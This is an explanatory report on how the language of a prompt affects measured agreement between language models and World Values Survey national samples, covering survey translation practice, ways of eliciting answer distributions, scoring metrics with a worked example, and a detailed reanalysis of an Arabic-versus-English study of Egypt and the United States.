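# Prompt language in comparisons of language models with multilingual value surveys

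## Language models, national samples and the language of the question

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on one. A model will usually answer when asked whether divorce is justifiable or whether most people can be trusted, and researchers want to know which people give similar answers. They usually take a questionnaire already used in interviews in many countries, put the same questions to the model, and measure how close its answers are to those of each national sample.

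Most early comparisons of language models with national samples used English prompts, as Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale point out in *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025). The people in those samples answered in their own languages, many of which current models can also read. When a researcher switches the question from English to Arabic or Chinese, the model's answers often shift, but studies disagree on whether the shift brings them closer to those of Egyptian or Chinese respondents. The shift is also harder to interpret than it looks, because surveys of people have long had similar trouble with translated questions.

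### The survey and its translations

The World Values Survey (WVS) is an international research project on people's values and beliefs. Since it began in 1981, its national teams have interviewed samples in almost 120 societies, in rounds called waves. Wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022, is the usual benchmark for language models. The organisers planned wave 8 for 2024–2026, according to the International Household Survey Network's data catalogue entry, *World Values Survey* (2024).

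Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, count 66 countries and regions in wave 7 of the World Values Survey, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The survey's rules require an effective sample (the number of interviews, adjusted for how the sample was drawn) of 1,200 in countries with more than two million people, 1,000 in smaller ones, and at least 1,500 in large and diverse countries such as China and Russia. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned smaller samples than the rules require. Interviewers questioned most respondents in person and were instructed to read each question exactly as written, without rephrasing or explaining it.

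The wave 7 master questionnaire of the World Values Survey has 290 core questions. The last 31 cover facts about the respondent, such as sex, year of birth, schooling and the language spoken at home. The others are mostly opinion questions, in several formats. One item reads "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer", and the respondent can strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree. Some other statements add a middle option. Questions about whether divorce, bribery or suicide is justifiable use a ten-point scale from "never" to "always". A set of economic questions puts opposing statements at the two ends of a ten-point scale. Other questions offer only two answers, and in one the respondent chooses, from a list of eleven qualities, up to five that children should learn at home.

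The response scales do not always run in the same direction. A 1 means strong agreement with the statement about working mothers, but complete disagreement with the statement that science and technology make life healthier and easier. A model that merely tends to choose low numbers would therefore appear to hold opinions. Interviewers record "don't know" when a respondent volunteers it but never offer it as an option, so a researcher has to decide how to treat a model that declines to choose.

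For wave 7, the WVS supplied its master questionnaire in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish. Each national team had to provide a translation in every language "spoken by 15% or more of the population". The secretariat and the data archive monitored the work, and every version went through several stages of validation before interviewing could start. Liu and colleagues state the rule more narrowly, as covering any language that is the *first* language of 15% or more, so a common second language could qualify only under the survey's wording. By their count, wave 7 produced questionnaires in more than 50 languages.

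Liu and colleagues, citing the survey's website, also report a second rule, that teams from countries that took part in earlier waves reuse their earlier translations of repeated items, so that a change in wording is not mistaken for a change in opinion. The survey's archive record for wave 7 contains the 15% rule but not this one. If teams follow this rule, it protects comparisons over time but also keeps poor translations from early waves in use.

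National teams also adapt the master questionnaire. They replace "churches" with "mosques" or "temples" where that fits, choose a regional organisation to take the place of the European Union, and leave some questions out. The Egyptian data file documented in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) lacks the items on whether homosexuality, prostitution and sex before marriage are justifiable, though it keeps the one on whether people would mind having homosexuals as neighbours. A score for Egypt therefore cannot use some of the questions on which countries might differ most.

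### From questionnaire to prompt

Researchers put a survey item to a model in a prompt, the text that the model receives. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) kept their prompts close to the original interview. They chose 94 questions and dropped those that depend on a person's own circumstances, such as happiness or trust in neighbours, and those that test factual knowledge. They also dropped five that referred to the direction of writing, which might have confused the model. Each prompt contained the question in the target language, the scale and the meaning of its end points, and an instruction to reply with a number as a citizen of the named country would. The researchers ran each prompt three times on OpenAI's GPT-4-class models of the period, averaged the replies, and compared the result with the weighted average for the people the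 WVS had interviewed in that language.

Other researchers also compare models with the WVS but give them quite different tasks. Liu and colleagues kept 144 opinion questions and asked the model what percentage of answers would fall on each option, after giving it five worked examples of the format. The reply is a verbalised distribution, meaning a spread of opinion that the model states in figures. Rystrøm and colleagues avoided direct questions because, they argued, such questions produce too much agreement and look nothing like ordinary use. They had the model imagine a survey of ten random people on a topic and write out the replies, which a second model then sorted into "pro" and "con".

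Studies also differ in where their translations come from. Liu and colleagues took their questions from the official WVS versions and used GPT-4, with a manual check, to translate only the surrounding instructions. Rystrøm and colleagues wrote their prompts in English and had GPT-3.5 translate them, also with a manual check. Kazemi and colleagues used the official versions and object to machine translation of the questions. If a model receives wording that no respondent heard, that wording may account for part of the gap between the model's answers and the sample's.

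A prompt also has to indicate whose opinion the researcher wants, which it can do in three ways. The one that gives the model the least information uses prompt language alone. The researcher asks in Danish, names no country, and treats the language as the sign of a Danish speaker. Rystrøm and colleagues prefer this method because people who use a chat assistant rarely state their nationality or age, so the language is often the only clue the model has. They want to see which population's opinions the model reflects by default, and they treat its ability to imitate a population on request as a separate question.

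A country instruction names the country explicitly by telling the model to answer as, for or about a person from, say, Denmark. A persona describes one respondent, such as an 85-year-old Danish woman, and may also give her schooling, class and region. The closing questions of the WVS collect these facts, so a researcher can build a persona from a real interview and compare the model's answer with that person's. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Liu and colleagues use "persona steering" for an instruction to pretend to be a member of the target country, which this report calls a country instruction.

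Researchers can combine these signals, but doing so limits what they can conclude. Kazemi and colleagues both named the country and asked in its language, so their error rates don't show how much the language contributed. Isolating the effect of language requires changing only the language of the prompt, as Liu and colleagues did when they ran the same instructions in English and then in the survey language.

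### Languages and countries do not line up

Many countries share a language, so the language of a prompt often doesn't identify a single country. Wave 7 includes seven countries where Arabic is the main language (Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia) and a dozen Spanish-speaking societies from Mexico to Uruguay. A question in Spanish does little to indicate whether the model should answer like a Peruvian or a Chilean, so if its answers are closer to the Chilean sample, the language alone cannot explain why.

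Kazemi and colleagues avoided widely shared languages because Spanish training text, for example, reflects the values of many societies. They favoured languages spoken mainly in one surveyed country, such as Burmese, Amharic and Shona. Rystrøm and colleagues instead included Portuguese because Portugal and Brazil have distinct patterns of values, and tested which country's values the model came closer to. They also scored each model against all speakers of a language, pooled across countries, which is arguably the fairer comparison when a prompt names no country.

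Singapore presents the reverse problem, because its sample includes several languages. Its 2,012 respondents could answer wave 7 in English, Malay or Chinese. IHSN records that 42.6% of them normally spoke English at home, 34.4% Mandarin, 9% Malay, 8.4% another Chinese dialect and 4.3% Tamil. Malay had a questionnaire even though its share was well below 15%, so the translation rule is a minimum requirement. The 86 Tamil speakers had no Tamil questionnaire and must have answered in another language. If a researcher asks a model questions in Chinese and compares its answers with the whole Singapore sample, many of those respondents never saw the Chinese questionnaire. The data file records the language of each interview, so researchers can split the sample by language. Kazemi and colleagues grouped respondents this way and used only languages with at least 175 respondents.

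The catalogue gives the survey language for all 1,200 Egyptian interviews as "Arabic" and does not specify the variety. Questionnaires are normally written in Modern Standard Arabic, which Egyptians learn at school. At home they speak Egyptian Arabic, which differs from it in grammar and everyday vocabulary. An interviewer who followed the rule to read the text as written would have spoken to people in a register they seldom use in conversation. It is hard to judge from the survey data whether this affected the answers. For the previous wave, IHSN's *World Values Survey 2012, Wave 6* (2021) lists all 1,523 Egyptian respondents under a single home-language code that does not distinguish dialect from standard Arabic.

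Standard Arabic also gives a model almost no information specific to Egypt, because it is the common written language from Morocco to Iraq. This is true even though a prompt in Standard Arabic closely matches the Egyptian questionnaire.

### Two readings of a language shift

Suppose that a model gives a higher agreement rating in Vietnamese than in English to the statement that children suffer when a mother works for pay, and that this brings it closer to the Vietnamese sample. One interpretation, which can be called the population reading, is that the Vietnamese answer reflects the views of Vietnamese speakers. The model would have learned these views from text they wrote, and a question in Vietnamese would elicit them. Researchers assume this when they use language as a stand-in for culture.

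The measurement reading is instead that the question, or the model's way of handling it, has changed without bringing in any population's opinions. Kazemi and colleagues asked native speakers to compare the official WVS translations with the English. The speakers noted that the Vietnamese version of this item says that children suffer when a mother "spends too much time working", which is easier to agree with than the English statement. Both a model and a Vietnamese respondent could agree with it more readily, even if the model had absorbed nothing about Vietnamese families. The alignment score, which measures how closely model and sample agree, would then rise because both had met the same altered sentence. The speakers also found that the Hausa word chosen for crime means terrorism, and that the Mandarin question about caring for one's parents omits "long-term". They used their own judgement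 about which differences were significant, and their list does not show how much any of them altered people's answers.

A model can handle a question differently in another language even when the translation is perfect. Rystrøm and colleagues found that models' answers were less consistent from one run to the next than resampled human answers, and that the inconsistency was greater outside English. Some of the models they initially tried replied in English regardless of the prompt language. A model that follows instructions less consistently in Danish, or favours a different part of the scale, will give different answers in Danish, and these may be closer to Danish opinion or further from it by chance.

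If the population reading is right, switching to Arabic should move a model's answers towards those of Arabic-speaking samples in particular, and on the questions where those samples really differ from others. If the measurement reading is right, the answers should shift with the wording of individual items, or in one direction along the scale whatever the topic. Both readings can be true of the same model, and a single rise in an alignment score is compatible with either.

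Survey researchers have the same difficulty with people. When Vietnamese and American respondents differ on the item about working mothers, the cause may be their attitudes or the wording each group heard. Measurement invariance would rule out the wording. It holds when a questionnaire relates to the underlying attitude in the same way in every group or language. *Measurement Instruments in Cross National Surveys* (Behr et al., 2016) argues that researchers must establish comparability first in the design and translation of a questionnaire, and must also check it after the interviews. Any problems that remain also affect comparisons between a model and a national sample, which further depend on whether the model interprets two versions of an item in the same way.

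Alignment scores cannot settle whether a model should answer differently in different languages, which is a normative question. Liu and colleagues start by expecting a model's opinions to follow the language the user writes in, but later suggest that the average of human opinion is the ideal target, since no model can match every country. These aims conflict, because a user who writes in Arabic would get the views of Arabic speakers under the first and something like a world average under the second. Others might want the same answer in every language. The WVS also asks whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. A model that agreed in one language and disagreed in another could score well against both samples while giving some users an answer that many people would call wrong.

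## How agreement with a national sample is scored

For the national sample's side of an alignment score, Liu and colleagues divide the number of people in a country who chose each option by the number who chose any listed option. If 600 of the 1,200 people who chose a listed option strongly agree with a statement, that option has a share of 0.50. The shares of all the options form the response distribution. The calculation excludes people who said "don't know" because that is not a listed option.

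It is harder to get a distribution of answers for the model than for the national sample, because a model normally gives one answer to a question and a sample gives a thousand. Researchers have to construct the model's distribution, and the method they use can change the score a good deal.

### Getting a distribution from a model

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a single character. Before it writes one, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A researcher can label the options A to D, stop the model where the letter should appear, and read off the probabilities of the four letters. Rescaling makes them add up to 1:

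share of option A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D))

One query yields a whole distribution, but the method assumes that a model's uncertainty about its next token can stand for disagreement among people. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested this idea by telling models how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asking for a flip. The probability of the token for heads should have matched the stated probability, but it was often far off.

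On survey questions, a model's token probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), a later paper by the team that ran the global comparison described earlier, measured this with normalised entropy. This is 0 when every answer falls on one option and 1 when the answers spread evenly. National samples in the World Values Survey averaged 0.77, while the token probabilities of three models averaged between 0.17 and 0.51.

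*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which covers ten models and eleven languages, avoids token probabilities partly because models divide text into tokens inconsistently across scripts. It also cites earlier work in which, for some models, the most likely first token did not match the model's written answer in more than half of cases.

Repeated sampling avoids the first-token problem because the researcher asks the same question many times and counts the complete replies. The result depends on the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so its replies are nearly all the same. At temperature 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities, so the counts approximate those probabilities and are usually just as concentrated. *LLMs and Cultural Values* ran each prompt twelve times, ten of them at temperature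 1, and on average 87% of the replies matched the most common one, so twelve runs of a model are clearly not much like twelve respondents.

Some researchers therefore repeat a question only to get a more stable answer, and use personas to produce variety. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) gave each model 303 personas per country, sampled five replies for each wording of a question, and kept the majority answer. This method assumes that a model's answers vary across personas about as much as the answers of real people with those characteristics.

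A model can also produce many answers within one reply. Meister and colleagues asked for a string of 30 letters, one for each imagined respondent, and found that models handled the biased coin much better this way. Rystrøm and colleagues similarly asked for ten invented respondents. These samples are small, and even 30 draws from the true human distribution differed from it by an average of 0.115 in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares.

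With a verbalised distribution, the model states the percentage for each option. These percentages usually match human samples more closely than the model's token probabilities do. In Meister and colleagues' tests, which covered American groups as well as national ones, GPT-4's stated percentages had a total variation distance of 0.229 from the human distributions, compared with 0.550 for its token probabilities. The token probabilities were even further away than an even split across the options, which had a distance of 0.363.

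Liu and colleagues asked models for percentages based on "your understanding of how humans may respond", even when the prompt named no country. The resulting verbalised distribution is a forecast about people, and the model might answer the question itself quite differently. For the three models in *Speak vs. Know*, the option with the highest stated percentage also had the highest token probability on only 56% to 68% of World Values Survey questions. Switching the prompt to Arabic could therefore change what a model states about people without changing the answer that an Arabic-speaking user receives, or the reverse. Two studies that elicit answers differently can thus find different effects of language without either being wrong.

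### Scores for single answers

When the model imitates individual respondents, the simplest score is exact match, the proportion of cases in which the model picks the same option as the person:

exact match = number of identical answers / number of comparisons

An answer of "agree" from a person who said "strongly agree" then counts for as little as "strongly disagree". An ordinal score gives partial credit for near misses. If the options are numbered 1 to n, the score for one comparison is

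ordinal score = 1 − |model's answer − person's answer| / (n − 1)

and the researcher averages it over people and questions. On a four-option item, a model that chooses 2 for a person who chose 1 gets 0 by exact match and 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 by the ordinal score.

AlKhamissi and colleagues report both an exact-match score and an ordinal score. Where the options have no natural order, or the respondent said "don't know", the ordinal score counts only exact matches. They also leave out every question on which an Egyptian and an American with the same characteristics gave the same answer, because such questions cannot show whether a model distinguishes the two countries. This makes sense for their purpose, but their percentages are not comparable with scores from studies that keep all the questions.

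### Scores for whole distributions

Most of the other comparisons are between two distributions of answers. Liu and colleagues base their score on the Wasserstein distance, which measures the smallest total movement of answers along the scale that would turn one distribution into the other. Moving a tenth of the answers by two options counts twice as much as moving them by one.

For ordered options the calculation is short. Let H₁ be the share of people who chose option 1, H₂ the share who chose option 1 or 2, and so on, and let M₁, M₂ and so on be the same running totals for the model. Then

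Wasserstein score = 1 − (|M₁ − H₁| + |M₂ − H₂| + … + |Mₙ₋₁ − Hₙ₋₁|) / (n − 1)

Dividing by n − 1, the largest possible distance, keeps the score between 0 and 1 however many options an item has. A country's score is the average over all items.

Another common score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. It takes the average of the two distributions, option by option, and measures how far each of them is from that midpoint. With p for the shares in one distribution and a for the shares in the midpoint,

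divergence from the midpoint = sum over the options of p × log₂(p / a)

where an option with p = 0 adds nothing. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the average of the two divergences, and the score is 1 minus that distance. The order of the options plays no part. AlKhamissi and colleagues make this point about Durmus and colleagues, who had used the measure to compare a model with national surveys. If everyone in a sample strongly agrees, a model that always answers "agree" scores 0, and so does a model that always answers "strongly disagree".

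### A worked example

Suppose a four-option item runs from 1, "strongly agree", to 4, "strongly disagree". The shares in the country's sample are (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). The model's distribution in English is (0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10). In the survey language, the model always answers "agree", which gives (0, 1, 0, 0).

The sample's mean answer is 1.75. The model's is 2.50 when prompted in English and 2.00 when prompted in the survey language, so the gap is 0.75 in English and 0.25 in the survey language.

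The Wasserstein score compares running totals, which are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 for the sample. The English totals are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90, which differ from the sample's by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05, or 0.75 in all. The survey-language totals are 0, 1 and 1, which differ by 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05, also 0.75 in all. Both distributions therefore score 1 − 0.75/3 = 0.75.

For the Jensen–Shannon score, the English distribution and the sample diverge from their midpoint by 0.176 and 0.141. The average is 0.159, its square root is 0.40, and the score is 0.60. In the survey language the divergences are 0.621 and 0.365, the square root of their average is 0.70, and the score is 0.30.

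| Measure | English | Survey language | Result of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between means | 0.75 | 0.25 | better |
| Wasserstein score | 0.75 | 0.75 | unchanged |
| Jensen–Shannon score | 0.60 | 0.30 | worse |

The three results differ because the switch moved the model's answers towards the agreeing end, where most of the sample is, and also made them all the same. A comparison of means reflects only the first change. The Wasserstein score reflects both, and with these numbers they happen to cancel out. The Jensen–Shannon score falls mainly because 70% of the sample chose options that the model never uses in the survey language.

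Single-answer scores introduce another preference. If the model gives the same answer for every persona drawn from this sample, an answer of 2 matches 30% of the respondents exactly, and an answer of 1 matches 50%. The average ordinal score is 0.75 for both answers.

The label on a score can be misleading because some researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence without taking the square root. In this example, that would make the scores 0.84 and 0.51.

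In practice the measures agree more often than this example suggests. Liu and colleagues compared their Wasserstein score with one based on average error and another based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and found correlations between 0.86 and 0.93, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the measures give broadly similar results, but weaker evidence that they agree on the direction of a small change. The average gains from switching language in their study are small, mostly one or two hundredths of a point.

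In the same example, an even split, with 0.25 on every option, also gets a Wasserstein score of 0.75, and its Jensen–Shannon score of 0.69 is better than either of the model's. So a model can match a sample fairly well by spreading its answers out, even if it has no information about the people surveyed.

Real samples show the same effect. In *Speak vs. Know*, an even split on every question scores 0.863 against Mongolia, 0.800 against the United States and 0.750 against Myanmar. With no country named, the three models' verbalised distributions scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the even split for Mongolia, but about 0.1 higher for the United States. Mongolia was still the second-closest match among 66 countries and regions for one of the models, OLMo-3.1-32B, whose training text contained almost no Mongolian. When the researchers mixed the stated percentages with the token probabilities,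 Mongolia fell to tenth place. They don't rule out some real agreement, but the flatness of the Mongolian answers probably explains much of the original rank.

If a model gives flatter percentages in one language than in another, that flatness could raise its score against a flat national sample. A study of prompt language should therefore report the spread of the model's answers in each language and the score an even split would get, alongside the alignment scores.

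### Correlations across countries and across items

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Its usual form, Pearson's r, runs from −1 to 1:

r = Σ(m − m̄)(h − h̄) / √(Σ(m − m̄)² × Σ(h − h̄)²)

Here m is the model's mean answer, h is the sample's, and a bar marks the average of all the values in the set. The formula can measure quite different things depending on what the set contains.

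A correlation across countries for one item shows whether the model puts the countries in the right order and relative spacing. For example, three national samples might average 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point question, while the model, asked in their three languages, averages 6, 6.5 and 7. The correlation is 1, although the model is four points too high for the first country and its averages vary far less than those of the samples. A distance score would show both errors.

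This version can compare survey-language prompts with English prompts that name each country, but it has no baseline of English prompts that name no country. The model's answer to such a prompt is the same for every country apart from random variation, so there is nothing to correlate. This version therefore cannot measure the gain from asking in Arabic instead of English when neither prompt names a country.

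The correlation across items for one country shows whether the model gives high ratings to the items that the country rates high. It allows a bare English baseline, but it can be high just because the model has learned a pattern that most countries share. For example, people in most countries rate family as more important than politics, and a model that had learned only this would correlate positively with nearly all of them. Researchers can remove the shared pattern by first standardising each item, subtracting the average for all countries and dividing by the standard deviation. A high correlation then requires the model to be above average on the items where that country is above average. *LLMs and Cultural Values* bases its correlations on standardised scores.

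### What a gain has to be compared with

Whatever the score, the effect of language is a difference:

gain = score in the survey language − score in English

The two prompts should differ only in language, with the same order of options and the same worked examples, if any. English is the usual baseline because most earlier studies used it and most of the text that well-known models learned from is probably in English. But English isn't neutral, since it is the survey language itself for the United States and New Zealand.

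A positive gain for one country does not show that the model has moved towards that country in particular. Its answers may have become flatter or moved towards the middle of the scale, which can bring them closer to almost every sample. To check for this, the researcher also scores the same two sets of answers against other countries. In the invented figures below, two models have identical scores in English, and the researcher then asks both in Arabic.

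| National sample | Both models, English | Model A, Arabic | Model B, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.78 | 0.82 (+0.04) | 0.82 (+0.04) |
| Jordan | 0.79 | 0.83 (+0.04) | 0.82 (+0.03) |
| Germany | 0.84 | 0.88 (+0.04) | 0.82 (−0.02) |
| Japan | 0.83 | 0.87 (+0.04) | 0.83 (0.00) |

A study that scored only Egypt would report the same gain for both models. Subtracting the average gain for countries where few people speak the language separates them:

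specific gain = gain for the target country − average gain for the comparison countries

With Germany and Japan as the comparison, Model A's specific gain is 0.04 − 0.04 = 0. Prompting in Arabic improved its match with those countries as much as with Egypt, so the improvement is not specific to Egypt. Model B's specific gain is 0.04 − (−0.01) = 0.05. Jordan does not belong in the comparison group because a real move towards Egypt should raise Jordan's score as well. Its survey language is also Arabic, and Liu and colleagues found that the Egyptian, Jordanian and Libyan samples closely resemble one another.

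Changing the prompt language can raise a model's scores generally, not only for countries that use the new language. When AlKhamissi and colleagues switched the multilingual model mT0-XXL from English to Arabic prompts, its ordinal score rose by 1.5 percentage points for Egypt and by about 4.5 for the United States. Liu and colleagues report the scores for each survey language only against countries that use it, so any gains in their results could also be general.

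The researcher can also hold the country fixed and vary the language. If German and Japanese prompts raise the score for Egypt as much as Arabic ones do, the gain comes from not prompting in English. The most informative design is to score every language against every country and check whether matching pairs, such as Arabic and Egypt, score higher than the rest.

Even a gain in agreement with only one country's sample may not reflect shared opinions. An altered translation, such as the Vietnamese item on working mothers, can bring a model's answers closer to those of the only sample that heard it. Comparing results across countries removes gains unrelated to the country, but it does not show whether the remaining gain comes from shared opinions or a shared translation.

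Interpreting a model's score also requires comparing it with scores between human samples. If a model and the German sample both scored 0.82 against Egypt, the model would be no closer to Egyptians than Germans are. Liu and colleagues compute such scores between national samples. They also score the average of all the samples against each country, and treat a model that scores below this average as under-aligned with the country. Three of their models, Aya-23, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, did not score above the average for any country when asked in English with no country named. Two random halves of the same national sample would score close to 1 against each other, which gives a realistic upper limit.

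A gain must also be larger than the variation between runs of the same prompt. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the share of runs that gave a model's most common reply ranged from 76% for a Llama model to 94% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a difference that would be notable for Gemini could be due to chance for Llama. Prompt language hardly affected this consistency, but it did in the study by Rystrøm and colleagues, perhaps because their models wrote free-text opinions.

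Liu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, which removes most variation between runs but not the influence of arbitrary choices in the prompt. To check for that influence, they shuffled the options, cut the number of worked examples and changed the percentages in them. The countries' scores before and after each change correlated at 0.97 or higher, so the ranking of countries is stable. But the correlation can't show whether a gain of 0.02 is stable, because a change that raised every country's score by 0.02 would leave the correlation at exactly 1.

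The choice of questions adds uncertainty too. Suppose the gain varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.10. Averaged over 144 items, as in Liu and colleagues' study, it has a standard error of 0.10/√144, or about 0.008. A mean gain of 0.02 would then be distinguishable from zero, but 0.01 would not. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the formula assumes the items are independent and many of them overlap. The survey has several questions on whether men should come before women in politics, business, education and jobs, and if a model's answer to one of them shifts, its answers to the others probably will too.

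## Asking in Arabic and in English about Egypt and the United States

Researchers who expect Arabic prompts to bring a model closer to Arabic-speaking respondents often cite AlKhamissi and colleagues. The team asked four models questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey in English and in Arabic, and scored each set of answers against both Egyptian and American responses. Their results therefore show whether Arabic prompts improve agreement only with Egyptians or also with Americans, few of whom speak Arabic.

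### Matched respondents and rewritten questions

The survey covered 1,200 people in Egypt and 2,596 in the United States. From these, AlKhamissi and colleagues matched 303 pairs, one person from each country, by sex, age, marital status, education and social class. Each persona included those five facts and the person's region. The researchers told the model, for example, to imagine being a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum, Egypt, who had completed higher education and belonged to the lower middle class. Every prompt named the country, so the study measures the effect of Arabic only in combination with a persona.

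Matching makes the two groups comparable, but neither group represents its country. Only 7 of the 303 pairs had a low level of education, while 125 had a high one. On average, the models' answers agreed more with those of people who had more education or came from a higher social class, so a full Egyptian sample might have produced lower scores.

The researchers chose 30 questions, most of them about trust, politics and security. They didn't have the interviewers' exact wording, so they had ChatGPT write four versions of each question from a description and the answer options. They machine-translated these into Arabic and had native speakers edit the translations. They prompted the models with every version five times at a temperature of 0.7.

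The researchers translated the questions into Arabic themselves, so Egyptian respondents never heard this wording. If Arabic raised agreement with Egypt, a mistake in the official translation could not be the reason, but a quirk in the researchers' translation could still have affected the answers.

All four models are now old. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat were trained mostly on English text. AceGPT-Chat is LLaMA-2-Chat with further training on Arabic and English, and mT0-XXL was trained on a more balanced mixture of languages.

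### Three patterns among four models

The table shows the ordinal score, which gives partial credit for near misses, as a percentage. The gap is the American score minus the Egyptian score.

| Model | Egypt, English | Egypt, Arabic | US, English | US, Arabic | Gap, English | Gap, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.08 | 50.15 | 65.95 | 63.77 | 18.87 | 13.62 |
| AceGPT | 46.15 | 49.49 | 54.55 | 51.12 | 8.40 | 1.63 |
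| LLaMA-2 | 47.95 | 44.67 | 63.90 | 62.29 | 15.95 | 17.62 |
| mT0 | 45.16 | 46.69 | 53.20 | 57.75 | 8.04 | 11.06 |

Prompting GPT-3.5 in Arabic instead of English raised its agreement with Egypt by about three points and lowered its agreement with the United States by about two. The gap between the countries narrowed from 18.87 points (65.95 − 47.08) to 13.62 (63.77 − 50.15). The population reading predicts this shift towards Egyptians and away from Americans. But the effect was modest. Even in Arabic and when imitating Egyptians, GPT-3.5 agreed with its Egyptian respondents much less than with its American ones. AceGPT changed in the same way, and its gap almost closed.

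LLaMA-2 did worse on both countries when prompted in Arabic than in English, and the drop was larger for Egypt. The drop on both countries suggests that the model handled Arabic poorly. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the drop for Egypt to the shortage of Arabic in the model's training text.

Asking in Arabic instead of English raised mT0's score for both the Egyptian and American samples, but more for the Americans. The gap widened from 8.04 points (53.20 − 45.16) in English to 11.06 (57.75 − 46.69) in Arabic. If Arabic had acted as a signal of Egyptian opinion, the gap should have narrowed.

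### The effect of leaving out shared answers

These scores leave out cases in which the Egyptian and the American in a pair gave the same answer, which makes the two countries' scores more likely to move in opposite directions. Suppose the Egyptian chose 1 on a four-option scale, the American chose 4, and the model chooses 2 for both. Its ordinal scores are 0.67 for the Egyptian and 0.33 for the American. If it then chooses 1 for both, the scores become 1 and 0. As long as the model gives both personas the same answer and stays between the two respondents' answers, any change that raises one country's score lowers the other's by the same amount.

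So a rise for Egypt and a fall for the United States, as in GPT-3.5 and AceGPT, are not independent pieces of evidence. A shift caused by wording could produce both as easily as a shift in the opinions the model reflects.

Besides the exact-match score, AlKhamissi and colleagues report scores for the full set of answers. The next table shows how much asking in Arabic changed agreement with Egypt, in percentage points, under each method.

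| Model | Ordinal, shared answers left out | Ordinal, all answers | Exact match, shared answers left out | Exact match, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +3.07 | +0.76 | +5.14 | +2.75 |
| AceGPT | +3.34 | +3.16 | +1.77 | +1.81 |
| LLaMA-2 | −3.28 | −3.95 | −2.27 | −3.49 |
| mT0 | +1.53 | −0.71 | −1.65 | −2.70 |

GPT-3.5 gains under every method, by anywhere from less than one point to more than five. mT0 gains under only one of the four methods, and only slightly. AceGPT's gain and LLaMA-2's loss vary less across methods. On average across the four models, prompting in Arabic raises the ordinal score for Egypt by 1.2 points when shared answers are excluded and lowers it by 0.2 when they are included.

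The drop in GPT-3.5's gain from 3.07 to 0.76 also means that Arabic helped less, and probably did harm, on the questions where the Egyptian and the American agreed. If the model had simply drawn on Egyptian opinion, it should have matched Egyptians at least as well on those questions. More likely, Arabic pushed GPT-3.5's answers in an Egyptian direction and also made it somewhat worse at the task in general.

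### How large a three-point gain is

The four versions of each question give an idea of how much a model's answers depend on wording. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the answer that a model gave most often across the four versions and computed

consistency = (number of versions with the most common answer − 1) / 3

which is 1 when all four versions receive the same answer and 0 when all four answers differ. As percentages, GPT-3.5 scored 84.17 in English and 81.20 in Arabic, LLaMA-2 79.15 and 73.87, and mT0 72.69 and 69.50. AceGPT was the least consistent, at 61.84 in English and 66.66 in Arabic. In English, then, its most common answer covered on average fewer than three of the four versions. AceGPT was the only model that answered more consistently in Arabic, so random variation is not an obvious explanation for its narrower gap.

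Changing the English instructions improved GPT-3.5's score for Egypt nearly as much as switching to Arabic did. The new prompt told the model to reason like an anthropologist about the person's background, values and circumstances before answering. With one version of each question, this raised the English score from 48.34 to 51.02, a gain of 2.68 points.

The paper gives no margin of error for the differences between languages. If the standard deviation of the gain across questions is 0.10, as assumed in the earlier example, the standard error for 30 questions is 0.10/√30, or about 1.8 points. A gain of 3.07 points is less than two standard errors. The 303 personas do little to reduce this uncertainty because they all answer the same 30 questions.

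### Which questions moved

For GPT-3.5, the gain on Egypt came from three of the seven themes into which AlKhamissi and colleagues sorted the questions: social values, political interest and participation, and security. These themes include 14 of the 30 questions, on topics such as the importance of friends, willingness to sign a petition, worry about losing one's job, and the choice between freedom and security. Arabic and English prompts matched the American respondents about equally well on every theme except migration, where English did slightly better.

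Arabic did not improve agreement in every case. Each theme has only two to eight questions, so a single badly worded question can matter, and some of ChatGPT's rewritten versions were badly worded. In the survey, respondents see a list of groups and mention those they would not want as neighbours. One rewritten version asks whether neighbours of a different race are "not mentioned in your neighborhood", which puts the interviewer's code for an answer into the question. Another asks how important it is to have immigrants as neighbours. Both belong to the social values theme, which has only four questions. GPT-3.5 may have matched Egyptians better on this theme in Arabic partly because the Arabic editors made such questions easier to understand, or because it interpreted a confusing question differently in each language.

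### Later models and more Arab countries

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, reached the opposite conclusion with far more material. They tested 26 models, including GPT-5 and five that specialise in Arabic, on 864 questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey and from the Arab Opinion Index, a survey of Arab countries. The comparison covers 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, 14 of them Arabic-speaking. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate the prompts and had bilingual speakers check the translations.

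Each model answered either as a person of a given nationality or as an observer estimating what an average person of that nationality would say. The score works like the ordinal score but compares the model's answer with the country's mean answer. The score fell for nearly every model when the prompt switched from English to the national language, by an average of 0.050.

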